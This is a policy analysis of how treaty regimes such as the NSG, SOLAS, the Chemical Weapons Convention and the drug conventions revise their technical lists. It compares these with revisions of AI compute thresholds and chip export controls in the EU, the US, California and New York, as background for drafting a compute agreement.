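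The NSG adopted conditions in June 2011, more than seven years after Bush's proposal, including that buyers belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept wide-ranging inspections. Argentina and Brazil had not accepted the strictest inspection agreement, so the text allowed a regional arrangement like theirs as an alternative. The G8 countries had agreed in 2004 to start no new transfers for a year, and they renewed that promise while the talks continued. This temporary measure covered much of the market because the G8 included several of the largest suppliers.

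By contrast, the NSG spent most of its 2010–2013 review on technical work. Its trigger list had hardly changed since the 1970s, and some of the technical limits were out of date. Governments made about 120 proposals and approved 54. They held nine official sessions of about a week each, along with informal meetings and online discussions. Evans found that commercial interests never prevented members from settling a proposal, but the review still took three years. Wassenaar's experts usually meet for about six weeks a year, and at that rate nine weeks of sessions would have taken 18 months.

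| Change | Talks began | Agreed | Main reason for the time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger trigger list | 1971 | 1974 | Defining the equipment |
| First NSG guidelines | After May 1974 | 1977 | Political agreement |
| NSG dual-use list | March 1991 | April 1992 | Detailed drafting, once members agreed on the need |
| Enrichment and reprocessing rules | February 2004 | June 2011 | Political agreement on who could buy |
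| Review of both NSG lists | 2010 | June 2013 | Technical work |

The enrichment case complicates the earlier distinction between changing a number and re-scoping. In 2011, members changed the conditions for selling equipment they had listed for decades, without adding any new kind of equipment, and this took longer than any other change in the table. States may find it just as hard to tighten a treaty's existing limit on inference if the tighter limit would lock in one country's lead over another.

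The nuclear groups have kept updating their lists since 2022. The Zangger Committee published a new version of its trigger list on 21 November 2025, and the EU's 2026 update includes changes that the NSG made in 2025. Russia belongs to both groups, so its dispute with Western governments has not stopped all revision of their lists.

In 2004 the NSG also adopted a catch-all rule, which helps governments require a licence for any unlisted nuclear-related item that a buyer may intend to use in a weapons programme. Officials who know something about the buyer can then act before the lists are updated. Such a rule would be difficult to apply to AI compute, because a developer moving from pretraining to inference might not buy anything new or deal with a suspicious customer.

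### What consensus costs and what a coalition can do

Wassenaar's calendar lets members agree on a change within a year, and the NSG agreed on its dual-use list in 13 months. Whether members act that quickly depends mostly on political agreement. Evans notes that several governments have vetoed every list change in a given year to make a wider political point, so even an urgent, well-drafted proposal can fail because of an unrelated dispute.

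The main exceptions are the NSG's list review, where technical work took three years without a serious political dispute, and the American delay over intrusion software, where the government supported a rule at the plenary and then could not apply it at home. The drafters of a revision clause could remove the single-state veto by replacing consensus with majority voting, but the agreement would still need enough expert meetings and a text that companies and researchers could accept.

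Experience since 2022 suggests that willing states can often move ahead without a state that objects, but the objecting state remains free to export items that the others have decided to control. Companies may also face different rules in different countries, and Helder warns of a patchwork within the EU's own market.

For most of the blocked technologies, that drawback has been fairly minor. A group of suppliers can restrict a product effectively if they make most of what buyers want. The EU's ban on dual-use exports to Russia also refers to the common EU list, so the ban automatically covers every item the EU adds. Russia therefore lost legal access to EU supplies of the same goods it had kept off the Wassenaar list.

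A compute cap would work differently because it restricts a country's own developers. If China blocked a limit on inference and the United States adopted it anyway, the limit would restrict American companies but not Chinese ones, and vice versa. Either government would probably refuse to adopt the limit first. A coalition would have more influence if it also controlled something an outside state needed, as the United States has tried to do with its limits on AI chips. Even then, that state could keep using the chips it already had and build more of its own.

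## Procedures built for faster revision: tacit acceptance and technical annexes

Consensus gives every state a veto, and ratification lets any state stay out by doing nothing. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the Chemical Weapons Convention and the UN drug conventions each have a procedure that partly avoids both problems. States can change a technical annex or list without ratification, and a government that objects usually has to act in time to block the change or opt out of it. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments also bind without ratification, but these three procedures can extend the rules to things they did not already cover.

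### Silence as consent in shipping

The IMO is the UN agency for shipping, and its main safety treaty is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, or SOLAS. Under the 1960 version, an amendment entered into force only after two-thirds of the parties had accepted it. Governments adopted six amendments between 1966 and 1973, and according to IMO's *Conventions*, none ever received enough acceptances.

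The 1974 version reversed the default for most of the technical rules, so that an amendment is accepted unless enough parties object. Article VIII, reproduced in full in i-law's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life*, requires a proposal to circulate for at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. The committee can adopt it by two-thirds of the parties present and voting, if at least a third of all parties are present. The amendment then counts as accepted after two years, or after another period of at least one year if the same majority chooses one. It fails only if, within that period, more than a third of the parties object, or the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant shipping by gross tonnage, a measure of ships' size. An accepted amendment enters into force six months later.

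Suppose 150 states are parties. Twenty write to accept an amendment, 30 object and 100 do nothing. Under the 1960 rule, the amendment would need 80 more acceptances to enter into force. Under the 1974 rule, it enters into force because blocking it would take 51 objections, and it binds the 120 states that did not object. The 30 objectors could still block it if they had half the world's shipping tonnage. This could happen, because Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands alone register more than 40% of it.

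By law, an amendment that goes through the committee takes at least two years from proposal to take effect, including 18 months after adoption. The minimum for MARPOL, the IMO's treaty on pollution from ships, is 16 months from adoption, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an article by the shipping association BIMCO. The IMO puts the usual wait at 18 to 24 months, which is hardly faster than the 19 to 27 months for Montreal Protocol amendments. The advantage of tacit acceptance is coverage, since an amendment binds every party that has not objected, whereas the Kigali Amendment bound 65 parties when it took effect.

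The IMO's rules on ship security show how the procedure works under pressure. On 20 November 2001, ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September, its assembly adopted the resolution *Review of Measures and Procedures to Prevent Acts of Terrorism* (2002), which started an urgent review. A special conference of SOLAS governments adopted a new chapter and a security code on 12 December 2002. The conference's resolution, IMO's *Consideration and Adoption of Amendments to the International Convention* (2002), set 1 January 2004 as the date of acceptance, less than three weeks beyond the one-year minimum. The rules entered into force on 1 July 2004.

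The new chapter extended a ship-safety treaty to port facilities without ratification. Governments also divided the code into a mandatory part and a part containing recommendations. Changes to the mandatory part go through tacit acceptance, but the safety committee can revise the recommendations under its own rules of procedure.

The rules took effect almost 34 months after the attacks and 18½ months after adoption. Shipping companies and ports could use those 18½ months to prepare because they knew the date, but many were still late. On the eve of the deadline, 19,377 of the 22,539 ships concerned had submitted security plans, but only 11,996 (53.2%) had certificates, according to IMO figures published by Zawya (2004). Among port facilities, 69% had approved plans on the day of the deadline, and the share later reached 89.5%, according to ICC's *IMB says security threats remain, despite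 new safety measures*.

### Article XV and the Novichok agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an annex that sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, the first of which carries the strictest controls. Article XV provides two ways to change the Convention. An ordinary amendment needs votes in favour from a majority of all parties, no votes against, and ratification by every state that voted for it. Changes to the schedules, and to most other annex provisions on technical or administrative matters, follow a simpler procedure.

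A state sends its proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council, a smaller body of elected states, has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends adoption and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. It enters into force for all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of the approval, and no state can opt out.

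In the Novichok case, the Council's 90 days ran from the proposal and included the Director-General's evaluation. On that reading, the full timetable is 360 days. A Council that acted at once could cut this to about 270, and it could recommend a wait shorter than 180 days. The 90 days for objections is the only period that nobody can shorten.

On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury on 30 June killed a woman. None of the schedules listed the chemical. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding it on 16 October, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), and the Council recommended adoption on 14 January 2019. Without an objection, the change would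 have entered into force around October 2019.

Russia objected on 9 April, a few days before the period ended, according to the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a set of reports for a network of non-governmental groups. Russia's own proposal covered five groups of chemicals, also including the one from Salisbury, but the Council had declined to adopt it because many members doubted that the fifth group met the criteria. Burundi objected to that outcome, also on 9 April, so both proposals went to the annual conference of all parties in November.

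OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the four sponsoring governments held talks over the summer. Russia dropped the fifth group in September, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November. They entered into force on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). That was 27 months after the attack and about eight months later than it would have been if nobody had objected.

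A single state could not have blocked the change permanently. When an objection sends a proposal to the conference, the parties try to reach consensus, but after a 24-hour delay they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament* describes such a vote two days later, when the parties passed the OPCW's budget by 106 votes to 19 over Russian and Chinese opposition. A lone objector can therefore delay a change only until the next conference, though that may be almost a year away if the objection comes just after one. The parties could shorten the wait by calling a special session, as they did in June 2018 to let the OPCW identify who had used chemical weapons.

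Some governments may need longer to apply a change. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the new entries came into force for Canada, one of the original sponsors. That date is hard to reconcile with Article XV and may reflect the time needed to change Canadian law.

The delay did limited harm because the Convention's ban does not depend on its list. Any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if someone uses it to hurt people, so the Salisbury attack was already illegal in 2018. Listing the Novichoks added duties to declare them and accept inspections. A pretraining-only compute cap would have no general prohibition of this kind behind it.

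### Fentanyl and the listing of whole classes

The makers of illegal drugs often respond to a new listing by changing the molecule. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, has been under the strict controls of the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs since 1964. Its molecule includes a chain of three carbon atoms. Shortening that chain to two atoms makes acetylfentanyl, and lengthening it to four makes butyrfentanyl. Both are also opioids. The Convention automatically covers some relatives of a listed drug, such as its salts, but fentanyl's listing did not cover these two.

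Under Article 3 of the Convention, a government or the World Health Organization (WHO) can propose adding a drug by notifying the UN Secretary-General. WHO experts assess how likely people are to abuse it and how harmful it is. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 elected member states, then votes on the WHO's recommendation. A simple majority of those voting is enough, and the decision binds each party on the day it receives notice. A party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision, but it remains in effect during the review.

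The treaty sets no minimum period for these steps, so in principle a drug could be under control within days of the WHO's recommendation. The Commission can also impose provisional controls before the WHO has finished its review. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, which covers drugs such as amphetamines and LSD, is slower. Decisions under it require the votes of two-thirds of all Commission members and normally take effect after 180 days.

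Carfentanil, a fentanyl relative that vets use to sedate elephants, shows how long the 1961 procedure can take. It caused a wave of overdoses in Ohio in July 2016. China, where much of the supply came from, controlled it on 1 March 2017. The WHO's experts reviewed it in November 2017, and the Commission voted to list it on 14 March 2018, 20 months after the overdoses began.

The Commission listed five other fentanyls at the same meeting. Between 2016 and 2020 it added 14 in all, naming each one individually. Sellers could see from each decision which molecules to avoid, and they needed only one unlisted variant to stay outside the list.

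Some governments had listed the whole class instead. The United Kingdom introduced a general definition of fentanyls in 1986. The US Drug Enforcement Administration did so by temporary order on 6 February 2018, three months after announcing its plan. Its definition covers five kinds of change to fentanyl's structure. One is replacing the three-carbon group with any other group of the same chemical type, which covers acetylfentanyl, butyrfentanyl and variants that nobody has made yet. Congress extended the order several times and made it permanent in July 2025. Xi promised Trump a similar rule on 1 December 2018, and China's took effect five months later, on 1 May 2019.

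The Commission listed substances individually during those years. Article 3 makes this hard to avoid because it requires WHO findings about a particular substance, and most members of a chemical class have never been tested.

New fentanyl variants became much rarer in American seizures after the two national decisions, which suggests that class listing worked against small changes to the molecule. Class listing did not reduce the supply of ordinary fentanyl. Chinese suppliers sold the ingredients to Mexican groups, which made the drug, and American deaths kept rising for several years. Some makers also turned to nitazenes, an unrelated family of opioids. The Commission began listing these one at a time in 2021, and China controlled them as a class in July 2025.

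The chemical weapons case shows that states can agree on class definitions. The American, Canadian and Dutch proposal covered two families of compounds. The compounds in each family share a basic structure with several positions where the attached carbon group can vary, mostly up to ten carbon atoms. Even counting only straight chains, the first family includes several thousand chemicals. Russia's final proposal combined two families with two individually named chemicals.

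Class listing is the closest precedent for a rule that anticipates substitution, but it works only when drafters can describe what future substitutes will have in common. The fentanyl definition covered unknown molecules because they would share a known structure, so it could not have covered nitazenes, which have similar effects but a different structure. A definition based on effects would have been broader, although officials would have had to test each new drug before applying it.

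### Gaps, contested consent and harmless items

Opt-outs can leave gaps. A government that objects to a SOLAS amendment is not bound by it, and any other government can exempt itself for up to a year after the amendment takes effect. But states that have accepted the amendment don't have to recognise an objector's certificates on the matters it covers. Shipowners therefore have a reason to want their government to accept the amendment, because their ships need to enter foreign ports. This penalty would be harder to copy for AI, since data centres don't need to enter foreign ports. Under the 1971 drug convention, a state can reject some of the controls on a newly listed substance in exceptional circumstances, but it must still apply a minimum set.

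States may also refuse to let silence bind them on matters they care about. The IMO's Net-Zero Framework would limit greenhouse gas emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limits. Members approved the draft in April 2025 and planned to adopt it in October as an amendment to MARPOL, so that it could enter into force by tacit acceptance in late 2027. At the October meeting, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed explicit acceptance instead, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. BIMCO points out that this would have made the start date uncertain and probably much later, while the text contained fixed dates that assumed tacit acceptance.

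Members never voted on the proposal. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn, and members voted 57 to 49 to do so for a year, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*. Another committee meeting ended without agreement in early December 2026, pushing adoption into 2027, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). Even if members adopted the framework in January 2027, the 16-month minimum means it couldn't enter into force before May 2028.

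Tacit acceptance can move a delay from after the decision to before it, because states that can't stay out by doing nothing have more reason to fight adoption. Legally, states accepted this procedure when they joined the treaty and can still object, but this common defense did not persuade the framework's opponents.

The dispute was also about scope. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that several delegations thought any system of mandatory contributions fell outside MARPOL's annex on air pollution. According to BIMCO, the IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could include one if they chose. Governments accepted a comparable extension of SOLAS to ports in 2002, when few wanted to oppose measures against terrorism. Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with such arguments better than SOLAS or MARPOL, because it states that all changes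 to the list of chemicals follow the simplified procedure, however political they are.

Listing a whole class can restrict harmless items too. In tests for the US government, some substances within the fentanyl definition had little or no opioid effect, and scientists complained that the strict controls made it harder to study possible medicines and overdose treatments. Exemptions can reduce this problem. The US law of 2025 made it easier to get permission for research, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows small quantities of its most restricted chemicals for medical, research and protective purposes. An overly broad listing mattered little for the Novichoks because almost nobody had a legitimate use for them, but it would matter far more for inference, which has hundreds of millions of ordinary users.

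### Where the months went

The table divides each case at the start of formal work and at the vote. Formal work means the IMO's review, the first proposal to the OPCW and the WHO's expert meeting.

| Case | First public sign to formal work | Formal work to adoption | Adoption to entry into force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship security, 2001–2004 | 2 months | 13 months | 18½ months | 34 months |
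| Novichok agents, 2018–2020 | 7 months | 13 months | 6 months | 27 months |
| Carfentanil, 2016–2018 | 16 months | 4 months | about 1 month | about 21 months |

Drafters' choices cause most of the variation in the wait after adoption. Opioid listings take effect almost immediately because the treaty makes them binding as soon as governments are notified. The IMO's long wait gave ships and ports time to comply, so part of it would have been necessary under any procedure. The fixed start date also let governments change their national rules during the wait instead of after it.

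The decision took 13 months in two of the three cases, even though neither body required unanimity. The IMO had to write a new code and call a conference. In the Novichok case, the delay came from one objection and the wait for an annual meeting, and a special session could have shortened it by several months. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs decided faster because it votes every spring on recommendations that the WHO's experts prepare the previous autumn.

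None of the procedures shortened the time before formal work began. The IMO reacted in ten weeks to an attack that everyone had seen. Carfentanil had been killing people for 16 months before the WHO's experts reviewed it, although China controlled it in the meantime. A class definition avoids this stage, the vote and the wait for every variant it covers, because nobody has to revise the list.

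## How existing AI compute thresholds and chip controls have been revised

No compute treaty exists, but the EU, the United States and two American states have put compute figures into their own rules and then had to deal with changes in the technology. None of them needs a foreign government's consent, so they should be able to move faster than a treaty body. If one authority takes a year to close a gap in its rules, rival states negotiating together will probably need longer.

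### The EU threshold and the power to change it

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, six weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

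The Commission, the EU's executive, can change the threshold by delegated act, a measure it adopts under a power granted in the law itself. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. A new threshold could therefore apply three to six months after adoption, without ratification or new national laws, whereas Montreal Protocol adjustments have taken eight to ten months. The same power lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could in principle respond to reasoning models without changing the compute threshold.

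The European Commission "must adjust" the AI Act's compute threshold "when necessary", according to its *General FAQ*, but it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

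EU legislators have even amended the Act without changing its 10^25 threshold. The Commission proposed the amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and they entered into force about eight months later, on 27 July 2026. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems and banned apps that create fake intimate images. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the threshold, and neither does the account of the main changes in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The EU can evidently amend the law itself within a year when its institutions agree on the need.

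One reason for the delay may be that there are grounds for both raising and lowering the threshold. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) notes that the threshold is fixed while the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. At that growth rate, training compute would catch up with a tenfold increase in about 20 months. But DeepSeek-R1, which roughly matched o1, already falls well below 10^25 FLOP. Raising the threshold would exempt more ordinary models, but also more capable reasoning models.

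The Act also lets the Commission designate models that fall below the threshold, like R1, if their capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the panel of 60 experts had held its first meeting by late July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force. Citing an internal document, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had also given low priority to further rules on the criteria for designation. The Commission can still designate models under the Act's existing criteria.

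### How the guidelines widened the count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) left the Act's compute threshold unchanged but clarified what developers must count towards it. The Commission published them on 18 July 2025, ten months after the release of o1-preview. Caputo had doubted that the Act's wording could cover reasoning models unless officials interpreted it broadly, and the guidelines show how broadly the Commission interprets it.

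The Act's preamble describes training compute as including all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The guidelines turn this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to changing its weights. The relevant annex does not mention reinforcement learning, but the compute used for it counts because reinforcement learning changes the weights.

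Inference used to make training data can count too. If a developer generates 100 unpublished samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. The same reasoning should cover a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, including failed ones, although the Commission does not discuss that case. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^24 to generate unpublished training data. Under the guidelines, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold, whereas a rule that covered only pretraining would count 8 × 10^24.

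This brings much of the data-generation route within the EU's rules, but developers could exploit several exemptions. They need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data or to train reward models, which score another model's answers. In distillation, which transfers abilities from a "parent" model to a smaller one, they can also leave out the compute used to train the parent. A small model can therefore get much of its ability from a very large training run that isn't counted in its total.

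If the original developer keeps training a model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the model's total. If another company modifies the model, that company normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that already poses systemic risk.

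The one-third rule would have missed one of the best-documented cases of the 2024 shift. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning that produced R1 used about 20% as much compute as pretraining its base model, so a different company doing the same work on that base model would have stayed below one third. The rule can also leave a model above 10^25 FLOP without a responsible developer. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the second company has used only 31% of the original amount. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could judge such a case differently.

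The EU extended its compute total to cover reinforcement learning and private synthetic data without amending the Act, but the total still excludes compute used to answer customers. The Act's preamble refers to activities "prior to deployment", and guidance can't easily extend those words to a model already in use.

The Commission also used guidance to change a different number quickly. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that the consultation draft of April 2025 suggested 10^22 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, while the final text, less than three months later, used 10^23. The Commission explained that the smaller models behind the draft figure came from academic groups and non-profit researchers, whom the Act was not mainly meant to cover. It could make this change alone because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model includes no figure.

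The method does not seem to have changed since. Mayer Brown gives two dates in 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, but it describes the same 10^23 criterion as in 2025, so the dates are weak evidence of a revision. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The Commission could not fine developers of these models until 2 August 2026, nearly 23 months after o1-preview's release.

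### Chips redesigned to fit American limits

American export controls show how quickly a company can respond to a precise technical limit. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that met two conditions at once. One was high processing performance, calculated as:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The controls covered chips that met two conditions. The first was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was an interconnect, the link through which chips exchange data, that could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, because it performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and its interconnect ran at exactly 600 gigabytes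 a second.

On 7 November, Nvidia disclosed the A800, a replacement for the A100 in the Chinese market. It processed data as fast as the A100, but its interconnect ran at 400 gigabytes a second, so it did not meet the second condition and needed no licence. Nvidia had a little extra time to prepare, because the government had told it in late August that the A100 would need a licence. In March 2023 the company confirmed the H800, a similar version of its newer H100.

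A slower interconnect makes it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, but engineers can partly work around it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 H800s in a little under two months. The restriction therefore left it with enough computing power to produce the first open model comparable to o1.

On 17 October 2023, the Commerce Department announced a rule that dropped the interconnect condition, so a data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more would need a licence however slowly it exchanged data with other chips. The rule also limited performance density, so that buyers couldn't get around it with many small chips. It was due to take effect in November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the main restriction applied immediately. The government had taken eleven and a half months to close the gap after the A800 was disclosed.

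Nvidia did not publish separate sales figures for the redesigned chips. It reported data-centre revenue of $47.5 billion for the year ending 28 January 2024. About 14% of that, or roughly $6.7 billion, came from China. The China figure includes other products, such as networking equipment, and the year doesn't exactly match the eleven and a half months. It still suggests that Chinese customers bought several billion dollars' worth of chips and related equipment before the new rule, and they could keep using them afterwards.

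Reports of another redesign, the H20, appeared in November 2023. It scored 2,368, just under a lower limit of 2,400 in the new rule, and its density of 2.9 was below the 3.2 at which a chip with that score would have needed a licence. The H20 was poor for pretraining, but its fast memory made it good for inference. The memory could deliver 4 terabytes of data a second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. When a model generates a long answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than processing speed.

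The 2023 rule had thus left much the same gap as a pretraining-only cap. On 9 April 2025, 17 months after the first reports of the H20, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. The requirement took effect immediately and also covered other chips with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth, so officials had changed the metric, not just the threshold. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that included the letter, all made before the requirement took effect.

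The government reversed this policy within about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20, and in August the company agreed to hand over 15% of the resulting revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a far stronger chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule loosened the controls by allowing case-by-case approval of chips with a total processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule made memory bandwidth a general criterion for the first time.

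The broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost any country, and to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. On 13 May, two days before most companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

Revising chip criteria also can't solve every problem with chip controls. Ansari points out that the controls are based on the assumption that officials can stop buyers from renting equivalent computing power through the cloud or combining weaker chips, but don't provide the means to do so. Both workarounds would matter for a compute treaty, since a developer could spread inference across rented machines in several countries.

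### California and New York count reinforcement learning

American state legislators had more time to take reasoning models into account. California's first attempt, SB 1047, set a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, the final version also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, 17 days after o1-preview appeared.

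Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which makes developers of the largest models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. This can matter because Ord estimates that Grok 4's post-training alone took about 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, fifteen and a half months after o1-preview's release. It doesn't count inference for customers, and unlike the EU's guidelines, it doesn't expressly mention compute used to generate training data.

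SB 53 also requires an annual review, starting by 1 January 2027, in which California's Department of Technology assesses whether the definitions still fit the technology and recommends changes to the legislature. The department can't change the threshold itself. If a new method appears just after one report, almost a year could pass before the next, and legislators would then have to pass a bill.

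New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from these if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million, which would have partly closed the gap that the EU leaves for small models distilled from powerful ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments brought it much closer to SB 53, including in how it counts compute. An office within the state's financial regulator will report every year, which gives New York an occasion to reconsider the definition, though the report does not itself change it.

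### A filter and a cap make different mistakes

Critics of compute thresholds think that updating the number would not be enough. Caparelli Piochi argues that a model's abilities depend on both its weights and how much inference its developer allows, so no figure for training compute can describe them. Smaller models with extended reasoning can outperform models 14 times their size that run at standard settings. An AI agent may call a model hundreds of times to complete one task, so a safety test of single, short answers could miss what the agent can do.

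He proposes that developers declare the maximum amount of reasoning they allow for each request, test dangerous capabilities at that maximum, and keep records of the reasoning in high-risk uses. The EU could add these duties through technical annexes to its voluntary code of practice. The duties would work best where the developer runs the model itself, because anyone who downloads a model can set a higher limit.

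Pistillo and colleagues treat a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a mechanism for updating it. Defenders of thresholds don't claim that compute measures danger precisely, but developers can estimate training compute before they start, and officials can check it afterwards. Capability tests are more informative, but developers can't run them before training. Because the largest training runs cost so much, a threshold also spares small companies and academic researchers.

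This is a good defence of the EU threshold as a way of choosing which models to examine. If a harmless model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, its developer has to do extra paperwork and testing, and can argue for an exemption. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a worse mistake, because it may go unexamined unless the Commission notices and designates it. The defence is much weaker for a treaty cap, which forbids a training run instead of starting an examination. A cap deprives developers of every harmless model above it while still allowing dangerous models below it.

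Measurement errors would also matter more for a cap. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used almost 1.2 × 10^25. That margin is tolerable when the estimate is used to determine who has to file a notification. States that suspect each other of cheating would probably want a narrower one. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

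### Broad wording, rapid rewriting and scheduled review

| Change in technology | Response | Months | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800, November 2022 | US drops the interconnect condition, October 2023 | 11½ | Binding |
| H20, November 2023 | US requires a licence for the H20 and similar chips, April 2025 | 17 | Binding, eased three months later |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | EU explains what counts as training compute, July 2025 | 10 | Guidance on a binding law |
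| o1-preview, September 2024 | California counts reinforcement learning, January 2026 | 15½ | Binding, in a new law |

Broad wording let the Commission respond to reasoning models the fastest, because it only had to explain an existing law. That response was also the least certain, since a developer can challenge the Commission's reading in court, and the words "prior to deployment" set a limit that guidance can't remove. Treaty parties might not have a court that all of them accept. If the United States read "training" to include the generation of synthetic data and China did not, both could claim to comply while counting different things.

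The Commerce Department had the strongest powers and still took about a year or more for each revision. No ratification or foreign veto could delay it, but officials had to notice the redesigned chip, decide whether it mattered and choose a measure that would cover it, while Nvidia needed only to find a specification just outside the rule. The department's power to rewrite the controls quickly also made them easy to reverse, so companies and foreign governments could not rely on them for long. A treaty body with similar powers would face the same pressure from its members' chip makers and AI developers.

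Scheduled review is untested, because California's first report is not due until January 2027. It guarantees that someone will look at the definition, which would help where officials are busy or would rather avoid the subject. But the EU's experience suggests that a review may not lead to a change. Since 2024, the Commission has had a duty to keep its threshold current and a quick procedure for doing so. Experts and governments have publicly asked it to act, but after more than two years the threshold is still 10^25.

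## Drafting the scope and the revision clause of a compute agreement

Drafters have to decide what a compute cap covers at signing and how the parties can change it afterwards. The more activities the cap covers from the start, the less often the parties will have to use the revision clause to change its scope.

### Four ways to write the scope

The narrowest option is to cap pretraining only. This leaves companies free to adapt existing models and serve customers, but it postpones the hardest revision, since developers could move to reinforcement learning or inference as they did in 2024. The cap is also hard to inspect, because pretraining and fine-tuning change a model's weights through the same kind of calculation, and inspectors can't easily tell them apart by watching the chips. A developer near the limit could declare pretraining finished and call the rest of the run fine-tuning. Inspectors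 would have to examine the training data to challenge that label.

A cap on all training would avoid this dispute. It would have covered the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1 without revision. But it would burden companies and universities that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, although a limit well above the usual amount of fine-tuning would spare most of them.

Inspectors would then have to distinguish training from inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method that doesn't require access to the developer's code. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to change its weights, whereas a model that answers questions mainly sends out text. Inspectors could let chips exchange data freely within groups of 128 but limit each group's outside connection to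 roughly the bandwidth that text needs. The chips could still serve customers, but they couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run.

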